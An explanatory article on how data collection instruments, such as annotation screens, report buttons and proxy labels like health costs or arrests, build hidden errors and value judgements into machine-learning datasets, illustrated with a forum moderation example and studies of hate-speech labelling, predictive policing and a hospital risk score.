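# Hidden bias and value judgements in the tools that collect data for machine learning

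## What a data collection instrument is and how it can mislead

Machine learning programs learn from recorded examples. A data collection instrument is anything that makes these records, such as a thermometer, a hospital's billing system, a census form, the screen on which a paid worker labels photographs as "cat" or "not cat", or a language model that does the labelling instead. Whoever designs an instrument decides what counts as a case, who gets recorded and which mistakes are tolerable. People who later use the data seldom see these decisions, because the dataset contains only the results.

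Such decisions are implicit in the sense that they go unnoticed in the tool. Psychologists use the same word for people's unconscious attitudes, but a form can distort data even if nobody who designed it or filled it in is prejudiced. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) list instrument error, such as faulty calibration, separately from annotator bias, in which the people who label the data pass on their own prejudices. They also found that the machine learning literature rarely mentioned errors of measurement, although a dictionary of epidemiology lists 37 types of bias that can affect data.

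### From the decision to the table

Suppose an online forum receives more messages than its moderators can read, and its managers want a program that picks out the abusive ones. To train it, a small team sets out to build a table of 2,000 messages with a column headed "abusive" that holds 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Abusiveness is a construct, something the team wants to know about but cannot observe directly, as it could the length of a message. The team needs an operationalization, a rule that turns the construct into something recordable. It might borrow the one used in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), for which annotators sorted 540,000 tweets using the policy that Twitter (now X) had in force in 2022. A tweet counted as "hate" if it attacked a protected group, such as one defined by race, religion or gender, or promoted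 violence against it. Abuse and profanity aimed at anyone else counted as "offensive", and the rest as "neutral". That rule suited an audit of Twitter's policy, but on the forum it would not count a month of obscene insults directed at one unpopular member as "hate".

Other rules differ on what counts as hateful or toxic. The codebook behind *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) excludes messages that merely accuse someone of being hateful, unless they contain something else degrading. The definition in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) includes sarcastic jabs and jokes. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 71 had adopted an existing definition, 41 had stated their own and 23 reported none.

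Next the team needs messages. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that an average of 0.29% of tweets across eight languages were hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about six hateful ones, too few to learn from. So the team collects messages that users have reported, which makes the report button part of the instrument. Abuse enters the table only if someone saw it, objected to it and thought it worth reporting. The table therefore misses abuse seen only by members who have given up reporting, and it includes messages that a group falsely reported in an organised campaign against an opponent.

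Published datasets mostly use other shortcuts. Wang and colleagues counted 73 that searched for keywords, 26 that collected from pages or accounts likely to attract hate and 25 that followed particular senders, with many combining methods. *MISO-BR* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian Portuguese corpus of misogyny, cites a 2019 finding that part of the apparent accuracy of classifiers trained on keyword samples comes from the way the texts were sampled. *VARM-Bench* (2026), a Chinese collection of 8,000 posts and comments for training and testing models, has a fixed ratio of 55 harmful texts to 45 harmless ones, and its builders discarded replies that needed missing context. Both choices make sense for comparing models, but the ratio doesn't show how common abuse is, and a good score is weak evidence that a model can classify the kind of reply the builders left out.

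The forum's annotators, the people who assign the labels, then open a screen that shows one message above two buttons, "abusive" and "not abusive". *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites an experiment with speech in which "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" came across as neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice. Annotators cannot hear the tone of a written message, and this screen also hides the conversation around it. There is no "cannot tell" button, so an annotator who is unsure must guess, and the guess looks the same in the data as a firm judgement.

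Even when an instrument gives annotators many options, the data that people use may not preserve them. Annotators of ConvAbuse, a set of conversations between users and chatbots, used a scale from −3 to 1, where 1 meant no abuse, 0 meant ambivalence and the negative numbers meant increasingly severe abuse. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), later researchers reduced this to two values, which recorded neither severity nor ambivalence and used 1 to mean that abuse was present.

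Changing the interface or the team of coders can also change the answers, which is called an instrument effect. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, five coders labelled the English half of the data using survey software, and two other teams labelled the Danish half using a web app, all with the same codebook. If hate were more common in one half, the cause might be the language, the coders or the software. To separate these, the researchers would have to put the same messages through both set-ups.

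Three annotators read each of the forum's messages, and they will not always agree. The team goes with the majority, as did the builders of 48 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed. The builders of 27 datasets brought in extra annotators, and the builders of nine discarded the disputed items. Discarding them makes the table tidier but removes the hard cases that the program will later meet. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) point out in *The worst of both worlds* that majority voting loses the spread of opinion. A message that two of the three annotators found vile gets the same 1 in the table as a message that all three found vile.

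That 1 is the label, the recorded answer that the program will learn to predict and that the team will use to score its predictions. The borrowed definition, the report button, the missing thread and the outvoted annotator all affected the label, but none of them appears in the table.

### Reliability and validity

A team that wants to defend its table usually starts with agreement. Reliability is how far an instrument gives the same answer when someone applies it again in the same way, and agreement between annotators is the usual evidence for it. Raw agreement flatters, because two people pressing buttons at random will often match. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

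kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the Balkan study, the paper's two authors labelled every comment themselves. They agreed on 94% of the comments, compared with roughly half expected by chance, which gave a kappa of 0.87. Tonneau and colleagues used a version of kappa for three annotators and got 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

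Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the construct it is said to measure. The definition in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* concerns communication that causes emotional or psychological harm, but the labels record what two readers thought of the comments. A kappa of 0.87 shows that the two readers largely agreed, which has little bearing on whether the comments harmed anyone. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats validity as a matter of degree that needs several kinds of evidence. Tests for validity exist, and a high agreement figure cannot replace them.

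### Three kinds of error

The standard way to think about a faulty record fits on one line:

recorded value = true value + error

Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain the difference between random and systematic error. Someone who measures a person many times with an accurate ruler gets slightly different readings, because they tilt the ruler or misread it. These errors are random, and their average shrinks towards zero as the readings accumulate. If the ruler is missing its first centimetre, every reading comes out a centimetre too high. This error is systematic, and averaging more readings doesn't remove it.

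Differential error is error whose size or direction depends on the group. People tend to overstate their height on dating websites, and research that Jacobs and Wallach cite found that men do so more often than women and by a larger amount. Anyone who used those profiles to compare men's and women's heights would overestimate the difference.

All three kinds of error appear in the forum's table, as a 0 that should be a 1 or the reverse. A tired annotator who sometimes hits the wrong button makes random errors, and majority voting removes most of these. If each of three annotators errs independently on 10% of messages, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Voting can't correct the errors caused by the missing thread. A threat that makes sense only as a reply to an earlier message looks harmless to all three annotators, so the table records a unanimous 0. Differential error would occur if the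 annotators misread the slang of one group. *MISO-BR* cites 2019 research showing that toxicity labels can penalise dialects whose speakers are already at a disadvantage. Those speakers' messages are then wrongly flagged more often, though the average error rate for the whole table may barely change.

### A representative sample, wrongly measured

Measurement bias is a systematic difference between what is recorded and the construct it is meant to represent. Sampling bias is distortion caused by who or what gets into the dataset. People often confuse the two, calling both "biased data" and recommending more data for both.

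The Twitter audit shows why that fails. Tonneau and colleagues started from every public tweet posted in one 24-hour period and drew 30,000 original tweets at random in each of eight languages. For that day and those languages, the sample has about as little sampling bias as a sample can have. Suppose someone wanted to avoid paying annotators and labelled a tweet "hateful" if it had disappeared five months later. Removal would be a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the construct. This would resemble existing practice. Wang and colleagues found that all but one of the datasets in their review with millions of entries consisted of comments paired with the platform's own moderation decisions.

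The annotators labelled 706 tweets in the random samples as hateful. Only 144 of these had disappeared, so the proxy would mark the other 562 as acceptable. It would make even more errors by marking acceptable tweets as hateful. Among replies alone, 18,217 tweets had disappeared, so hateful tweets made up less than 1% of everything the proxy would call hateful. Many users had presumably deleted their own tweets, and Twitter's data did not show who had deleted what. Account suspensions are certainly Twitter's decision, but counting only those would not work either, because Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the accounts behind hateful tweets and 8.2% of the others. The annotators' labels are also imperfect, with a kappa of 0.50, but this could hardly account for such a large mismatch, and a sample ten times larger would only measure the same mismatch more precisely.

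*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) makes the same point with two hypothetical projects. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, so she adds records of more women, which improves it. Her colleague's model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, marks women down. He also adds more women, but nothing changes because the new ratings come from the same raters. In the paper's notation, one function draws the sample and others turn constructs into recorded features and labels, so fixing the sampling function does not change the others.

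Their framework places seven sources of harm along the life cycle of a machine learning system. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the forum.

| Source of harm | How it arises | On the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world, even perfectly recorded, has features that nobody wants a model to repeat | Some groups attract more abuse, and the model learns to treat any mention of them as a warning sign |
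| Representation bias | The sample contains too little of some part of the population | Few messages come from speakers of a minority language |
| Measurement bias | Features or labels are poor proxies, or their quality differs between groups | Annotators misread one group's slang |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | A friendly greeting in one subforum is an insult in another |
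| Learning bias | The training objective widens gaps in performance | Training for overall accuracy favours a model that ignores rare kinds of abuse |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people whom the model will serve | The team tests the model only on reported messages |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a job other than the one its makers intended | Managers ban users by score, with no moderator reading the messages |

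Most of the harm that instruments cause falls in the rows for representation and measurement. Instruments also affect evaluation because they produce the test data. A program trained and tested on labels with the same fault will score well despite the fault.

### Missed facts and hidden value judgements

The error model assumes that a true value exists. Some questions about a message do have a true answer, such as whether the sender was replying to a threat or whether a word is a slur in the sender's dialect. If the annotation screen hides the thread, annotators lack facts they could have been given, and a better screen would fix this.

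No amount of context can settle other questions, such as whether an insult to someone's football club should count as abuse, or whether it is worse to delete a harmless message or to leave a cruel one up. The forum's team settled the first by adopting a definition and the second by requiring two votes out of three. If one vote had been enough, the table would contain more false alarms and fewer misses. These are value judgements, decisions about what matters or which error is worse, but in the table they become ones and zeros that look just like findings of fact.

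Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed concept from disputes over what the concept means. They argue that disputes over meaning are debates about values, and that people should hold them openly instead of hiding them in mathematics that those affected cannot easily follow. They think the two kinds of dispute overlap, since values also play a part in ordinary measurement.

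An experiment suggests that the difference shows up in the labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules, each forbidding three features, for four settings: office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. One group of participants reported which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if any of the three features was present. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and each group supplied 20 labels per item.

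In every setting, people who judged directly whether the rule was broken found fewer violations than the researchers derived from the factual answers. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the fact-finding group what the judgement was about, such as whether a comment was "respectful", did not remove the difference. The effect for comments was modest, with only 3.5% of individual comments receiving significantly different labels, although 20 answers from each group can reveal only large differences.

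A forum that collects facts about messages and applies its rule mechanically will probably record more violations than one that asks people whether each message broke the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues favour labels from people who judged this directly whenever a model will make such judgements. A forum's managers could reasonably reply that mechanical application treats everyone alike, while leniency may favour some members over others, and better data on the messages would not settle the disagreement.

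Many real disputes contain both faults. *MISO-BR* describes Danish research from 2021 in which the reliability of misogyny labels depended heavily on how the guidelines treated context, ambiguity and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves). The screen could show who is speaking and to whom. Even then, the forum's managers would still have to decide whether to permit the word, and annotators who know everything about the speaker may still choose different labels.

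## How a measurement error becomes a model error

A model learns to reproduce its labels, whether or not they are right. The effect of faulty labels on its predictions depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict an illness from patients' symptoms, and clerical errors have reversed 10% of the labels at random. Among patients whose symptoms give them a 90% chance of being ill, 82% will be labelled ill (nine tenths of the 90% who are ill, plus a tenth of the 10% who are not). Among patients with a 10% chance, 18% will be labelled ill. A model trained on these labels will predict probabilities that are too close to 50%, but it will still rank the patients correctly. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems that random label errors cause. The builders need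 more data to reach the same performance, and the model's measured performance is worse than its true performance because the test labels contain errors too.

If doctors instead overlook the illness more often in one group, the model underestimates how common the illness is in that group. Petersen and colleagues point out that testing the model on labels with the same fault will not reveal this error.

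### Two equally ill groups

Two numbers describe the errors of an instrument that gives yes-or-no answers. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases that it records as cases, and specificity (Sp) is the share of non-cases that it records as non-cases. If p is the true rate in a group, the recorded rate q is

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the true cases that the instrument catches, and the second is its false alarms.

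In a hypothetical example, two groups of 10,000 people, A and B, each have a true illness rate of 10%. Specificity is 99% in both. Sensitivity is 80% in A but only 50% in B, perhaps because doctors learned to recognise the illness from the symptoms typical of A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill, with the label "ill" | 800 | 500 |
| Healthy, with the label "ill" | 90 | 90 |
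| Recorded rate | 8.9% | 5.9% |

According to the labels, the illness is a third less common in B. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn this false difference. Among patients with a 50% chance of being ill, the labels mark 40.5% as ill in A and 25.5% in B. If the hospital offers a scan to everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, these patients will be offered one in A but not in B, although they are equally likely to be ill.

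The same labels also make a correct model look bad. Suppose a model flags exactly the 1,000 people in each group who are truly ill. An auditor who relies on the labels will find that its precision, the share of flagged people who are labelled as cases, is 80% in A and 50% in B. The model appears unfair to B because half of its flags there look like false alarms. If its builders respond by flagging fewer people in B, they will miss people who are ill.

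Errors that are equally common in both groups do not create a difference like this, though they can hide one. *Beyond survivorship bias*, a 2026 paper on safety models for drug discovery, shows that when sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same in two populations, the recorded difference is the true difference multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1). With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, a true difference of five percentage points shrinks to about four, and a difference of zero stays zero.

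### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure the damage by deliberately corrupting some training labels and testing the model on unaltered ones. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed 20% of the positive labels in a disadvantaged group to negative. They then compared the share of actual positives the model found in each group. On a set of chest X-rays, the gap between men and women grew from 0.01 to 0.09. On Adult, a dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000, it grew from 0.08 to 0.21.

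Removing 80% of the women from the training data had much less effect, with gaps of 0.03 and 0.09. The gap on Adult reached 0.21 again only when the researchers removed every woman. They also tried leaving the disadvantaged group out of training when a fifth of its positive labels were wrong. This narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but five of these improvements were small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence that mislabelling does more harm than under-representation is stronger than the evidence that a group is better off left out.

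The harm also depends on whether the model can identify each person's group from the data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) tested this by relabelling 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. It ran the test on 11 pairings of a medical image collection with a characteristic such as age or sex. It also measured how easily a model could identify the group from the image, using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sex was hard to identify from photographs of the retina (0.642) and easy to identify from chest X-rays (up to 0.986). Where the AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Above that, accuracy generally fell most in the mislabelled group. Deleting the column for sex or race therefore gives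 little protection if a model can infer sex or race from the remaining data.

Faulty labels can do further harm after training, when the builders choose the threshold, the score above which the model flags a case. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. They mislabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories, but only those whose images came from one manufacturer's machines, which had produced 89% of the collection. They then set the threshold so that the model would flag 10% of the images labelled as not dense. The model found 89.8% of the dense images from those machines when they set the threshold using correct labels, but only 51.8% when they used the faulty ones. Under the faulty labels, each mislabelled image that the model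 correctly flagged counted as a false alarm, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to get back to 10%.

### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For group B this gives 0.049 / 0.49, or 10%, which is correct. But if an analyst assumes that sensitivity is 80% in both groups, the result for B is 0.049 / 0.79, or 6.2%. The records fit either result, because a group with a true rate of 6.2% and a sensitivity of 80% would also have a recorded rate of 5.9%. Finding out which is right requires outside knowledge, for example from giving a better test to a sample of people from B.

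Researchers often estimate a tool's error rates by checking a sample by hand. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an automated scan found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. A check of 200 skills put the scan's sensitivity at 82.5% and its specificity at 94.2%. Correcting for these error rates gave an estimated true rate of 26.5%, close to the original figure because missed cases and false alarms almost cancelled out. The correction was much larger in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), where a language model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police logs and an adjustment based on human review reduced this to 5.0%.

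The correction is least reliable when cases are rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, warns that at a rate of about one in a thousand, false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is almost perfect. With a specificity of 99%, 10,000 reports would contain ten true cases and produce about 100 false positives. The checked sample must also resemble the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies error rates from 164 pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates stay constant. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that if posts that reach many people are also harder to label, error rates from a convenient sample will be wrong for the posts that matter most. Error rates from a single sample drawn mostly from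 group A would be wrong for group B in the same way.

Looking for labels that differ from a trained model's predictions is not a reliable substitute for checking labels by hand. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that a difference can mean that the label is wrong, the model is wrong or the image is hard, and that when the bias is severe, the model learns it and the differences become less frequent.

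Sometimes nobody can check the true outcome. COMPAS, an American tool, scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, but researchers can test it only against arrests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who were not rearrested had received high-risk scores more often than white defendants who were not rearrested. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked what would follow if arrests missed more of the reoffending by white defendants. They supposed that white defendants reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants, 12 percentage points above their own recorded rate. The effect on the disparities depends on whether the undetected reoffenders had high or low scores. In most of the possible cases, the disparities would be larger than those ProPublica found. In some, one measure would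 become equal between the groups, but different measures would need different assumptions to become equal.

The data cannot settle which possibility is true. Jones and Glocker argue that this problem is general, because every method of measuring or correcting bias relies on assumptions about how the data arose. Some of these are ethical assumptions about which differences between groups a model should keep.

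### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Labels are selective when the outcome is known only for people whom someone chose to test, release or accept. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court or committed another crime, which are the outcomes a risk score is meant to predict.

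Hospital datasets often record untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens when doctors also test some groups more readily than others, which they call disparate censorship. In the formula for the recorded rate, a perfect test means no false alarms and a sensitivity equal to the share of ill people who were tested. If 10% of each group is ill, and doctors test 80% of the ill people in group A and 50% of those in group B, the recorded rates are 8% and 5%. People who use the table see a 0 for each untested patient and can't tell that someone decided to record "not tested" that way.

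Training only on tested patients removes the false zeros but discards much of the data, and the model may do badly on the kinds of patients doctors seldom test. The problem is worse if the decision depended on something not in the records, such as a judge's impression of a defendant in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can then obtain only partial answers unless they make further assumptions.

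Selective labels also make it hard to evaluate a model, because the test data come from the same decision system that people want to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). Extra testing can help if the missing outcome exists, since an untested patient either has the illness or does not. But a rejected borrower never has a chance to repay the loan, so there is no outcome to find. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore separates these two situations. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose neurological recovery nobody could ever observe. It evaluates models on these patients using experts' opinions of what would have happened. Those opinions may be wrong, but leaving these patients out would test the model only on the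 clearer cases.

### When predictions decide what gets recorded next

The problem grows if a model's own decisions determine which outcomes its builders see. In a very small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of case, and every case of that kind turns out well. When the builders retrain the model on the accepted cases, its single coefficient rises to the highest value they allow, because no recorded outcome is evidence for a lower value.

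Similarly, predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send patrols, which then add new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which area the only officer visits. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, but crime in the unvisited area adds none.

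In this model the officer's records contain no errors, but the system still fails to learn the crime rates. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the system ends up sending every patrol to the second area. If the rates are equal, it settles on a split of patrols that depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start.

Reports from residents reduce the effect, because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues derived the long-run share of patrols, x, for the area with less crime:

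x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ )

Here λ is the area's share of all crime, and κ is a ratio. Its numerator is the two areas' combined reporting rate multiplied by the weight of reports in the data, and its denominator is the difference between their discovery rates multiplied by the weight of discoveries. At crime rates of 10% and 11%, the area with less crime should get 47.6% of patrols. It gets 46.4% if residents' reports carry half the weight, and 37.6% if they carry a tenth.

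These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation, based on Bogotá, in which reporting varied by district. Districts where victims reported fewer crimes received fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had.

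Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They found feedback loops both in predictive policing and in the older practice of sending officers to areas with many recorded crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than the older practice over this period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases, the feedback sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what a 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland had found. So feedback can magnify an imbalance in either direction, depending on the city's records.

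There is less real-world evidence. Semsar and colleagues also review a randomised trial of a predictive policing system, which found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use, so it could not confirm or rule out a feedback loop.

### Faulty inputs and unhelpful extra ones

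Errors also occur in the features a model uses to make predictions. Random errors in a feature usually make its connection with the outcome look weaker than it is. *Linking Potentially Misclassified Healthy Food Access to Diabetes Prevalence* (2025) measured this effect in simulations. When 90% of the places recorded as positive on the food-access variable really were positive, an analysis that ignored the errors underestimated the association with diabetes by about 9%. When only 50% were, the underestimate was as much as 46.5%. Increasing the sample from 390 to 2,200 did not correct the underestimate, but checking the true value for a tenth of the sample and modelling the errors almost removed it.

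Even an accurate feature can do harm when the label is biased. Many model builders take a "kitchen sink" approach and include every available feature, assuming the model will ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* why this can fail when the label is a proxy, such as arrest in place of crime.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little influence on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but the heavy policing makes another arrest more likely. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime.

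For a simple linear case, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out a feature if, among people who are alike in the other features, higher values of it go with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. Builders can check the feature's relationship with the proxy in their data, but they usually have to assume its relationship with the true outcome because they have no data on that outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more features generally holds.

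They tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from an American county. Because nobody knew who had actually reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without neighbourhood did better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record, but worse when they were sufficiently more likely to. Which model is better therefore depends on the assumption, and the simulations cannot establish which assumption is true.

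A second test used health data that included a measure of the true outcome. Two models were trained to predict patients' future medical costs, a proxy for their need for care. According to the paper's 2023 preprint, one model used 150 predictors and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the care programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

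### Two causes with the same symptom

An auditor can test a model for gender bias by changing the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application and comparing the predictions. If the predictions differ, the labels may be biased, or the model may lack some job-relevant information that is correlated with gender. In the second case, the model may use gender as a substitute for the missing information, even when its labels are fair. Amazon once built a hiring program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Most people blamed bias in the company's past hiring decisions, but *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) argues that omitted variables could have had the same effect.

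Researchers studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treating the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They converted the documents into text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, and trained a model to predict the scores. With the original scores, the model rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower on average than the female version, give or take 0.56. But after the researchers accounted for 396 criteria that the officers considered important, the scores showed no significant gender gap. The embeddings had probably failed to capture something relevant.

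Next they introduced a bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's. The embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, so the model learned the bias. When the changes averaged 2.5 points in each direction, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

The remedy for biased labels is better labels or fewer features, but missing information requires more features. A popular fix is to average the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, which guarantees that a model passes this kind of audit. In the experiment, this averaging penalised women for an apparent advantage that came from the missing information.

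Isley and colleagues had more success with a model that used only the 396 criteria, which a language model scored for each application. Adding the embeddings made models better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the original ones, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues would expect. The comparison somewhat favours the criteria, because the programme's admissions staff helped to write them and its officers gave the scores that were treated as the truth.

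## Recording one thing to stand for another

Expert scoring of every case is expensive, so people who build predictive models often train them on existing records, such as insurance claims, arrest records and hiring decisions. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithms in medicine, explained that an algorithm has to predict a single variable in the data. Health costs seem a reasonable measure of health needs, he said, because people who fall ill usually go to hospital and run up costs.

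Each of these records has another purpose, which affects what it contains. Hospitals file insurance claims to get paid, so the claims cover only the care that patients received. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to predict benefit fraud, which is hard to establish because it depends on the claimant's intent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that the department used a record of whether a claim contained any inaccuracy, which treats an honest mistake like a deliberate lie. St George's Medical School trained an admissions program on its own past decisions, and the program learned to screen out women and members of racial minorities.

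A record can mislead even when every entry is accurate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a neural network from the mid-1990s that was trained on Pittsburgh hospital records. It learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were unlikely to die. This was true, because hospitals treated them aggressively. Doctors who used the prediction to allocate beds would have given these patients low priority and so withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive.

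### Health care costs as a proxy for need

The best-known example concerns American programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its scores, its inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

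The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider the programme.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs (at the median score, for example, $5,147 and $4,995), so the score looked fair when judged by its accuracy on costs. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given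 score.

Both results can hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower on average. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A comparison of average costs would have missed the problem, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients).

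To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A replacement score would probably close less of the gap, because it would have to predict how many conditions each patient would have, while the simulation used the actual numbers.

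### Three labels for one programme

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among patients whose data was not used to train it.

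| Label | Share of all total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group accounted for less of the total spending than before, but almost as much of the avoidable spending. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by making the change.

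Doctors had a say in enrolment and could have corrected the commercial score, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million people. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

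### Was cost a mistake or a goal?

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software as Impact Pro, defended it in a statement reported in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The company said the research had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", and that the software also identifies gaps in patients' care that doctors can then address. *Can Algorithms Really Be Biased?*, a commentary for the trade site RACmonitor, argued that lowering costs is a reasonable goal that probably every payer pursues, including the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid.

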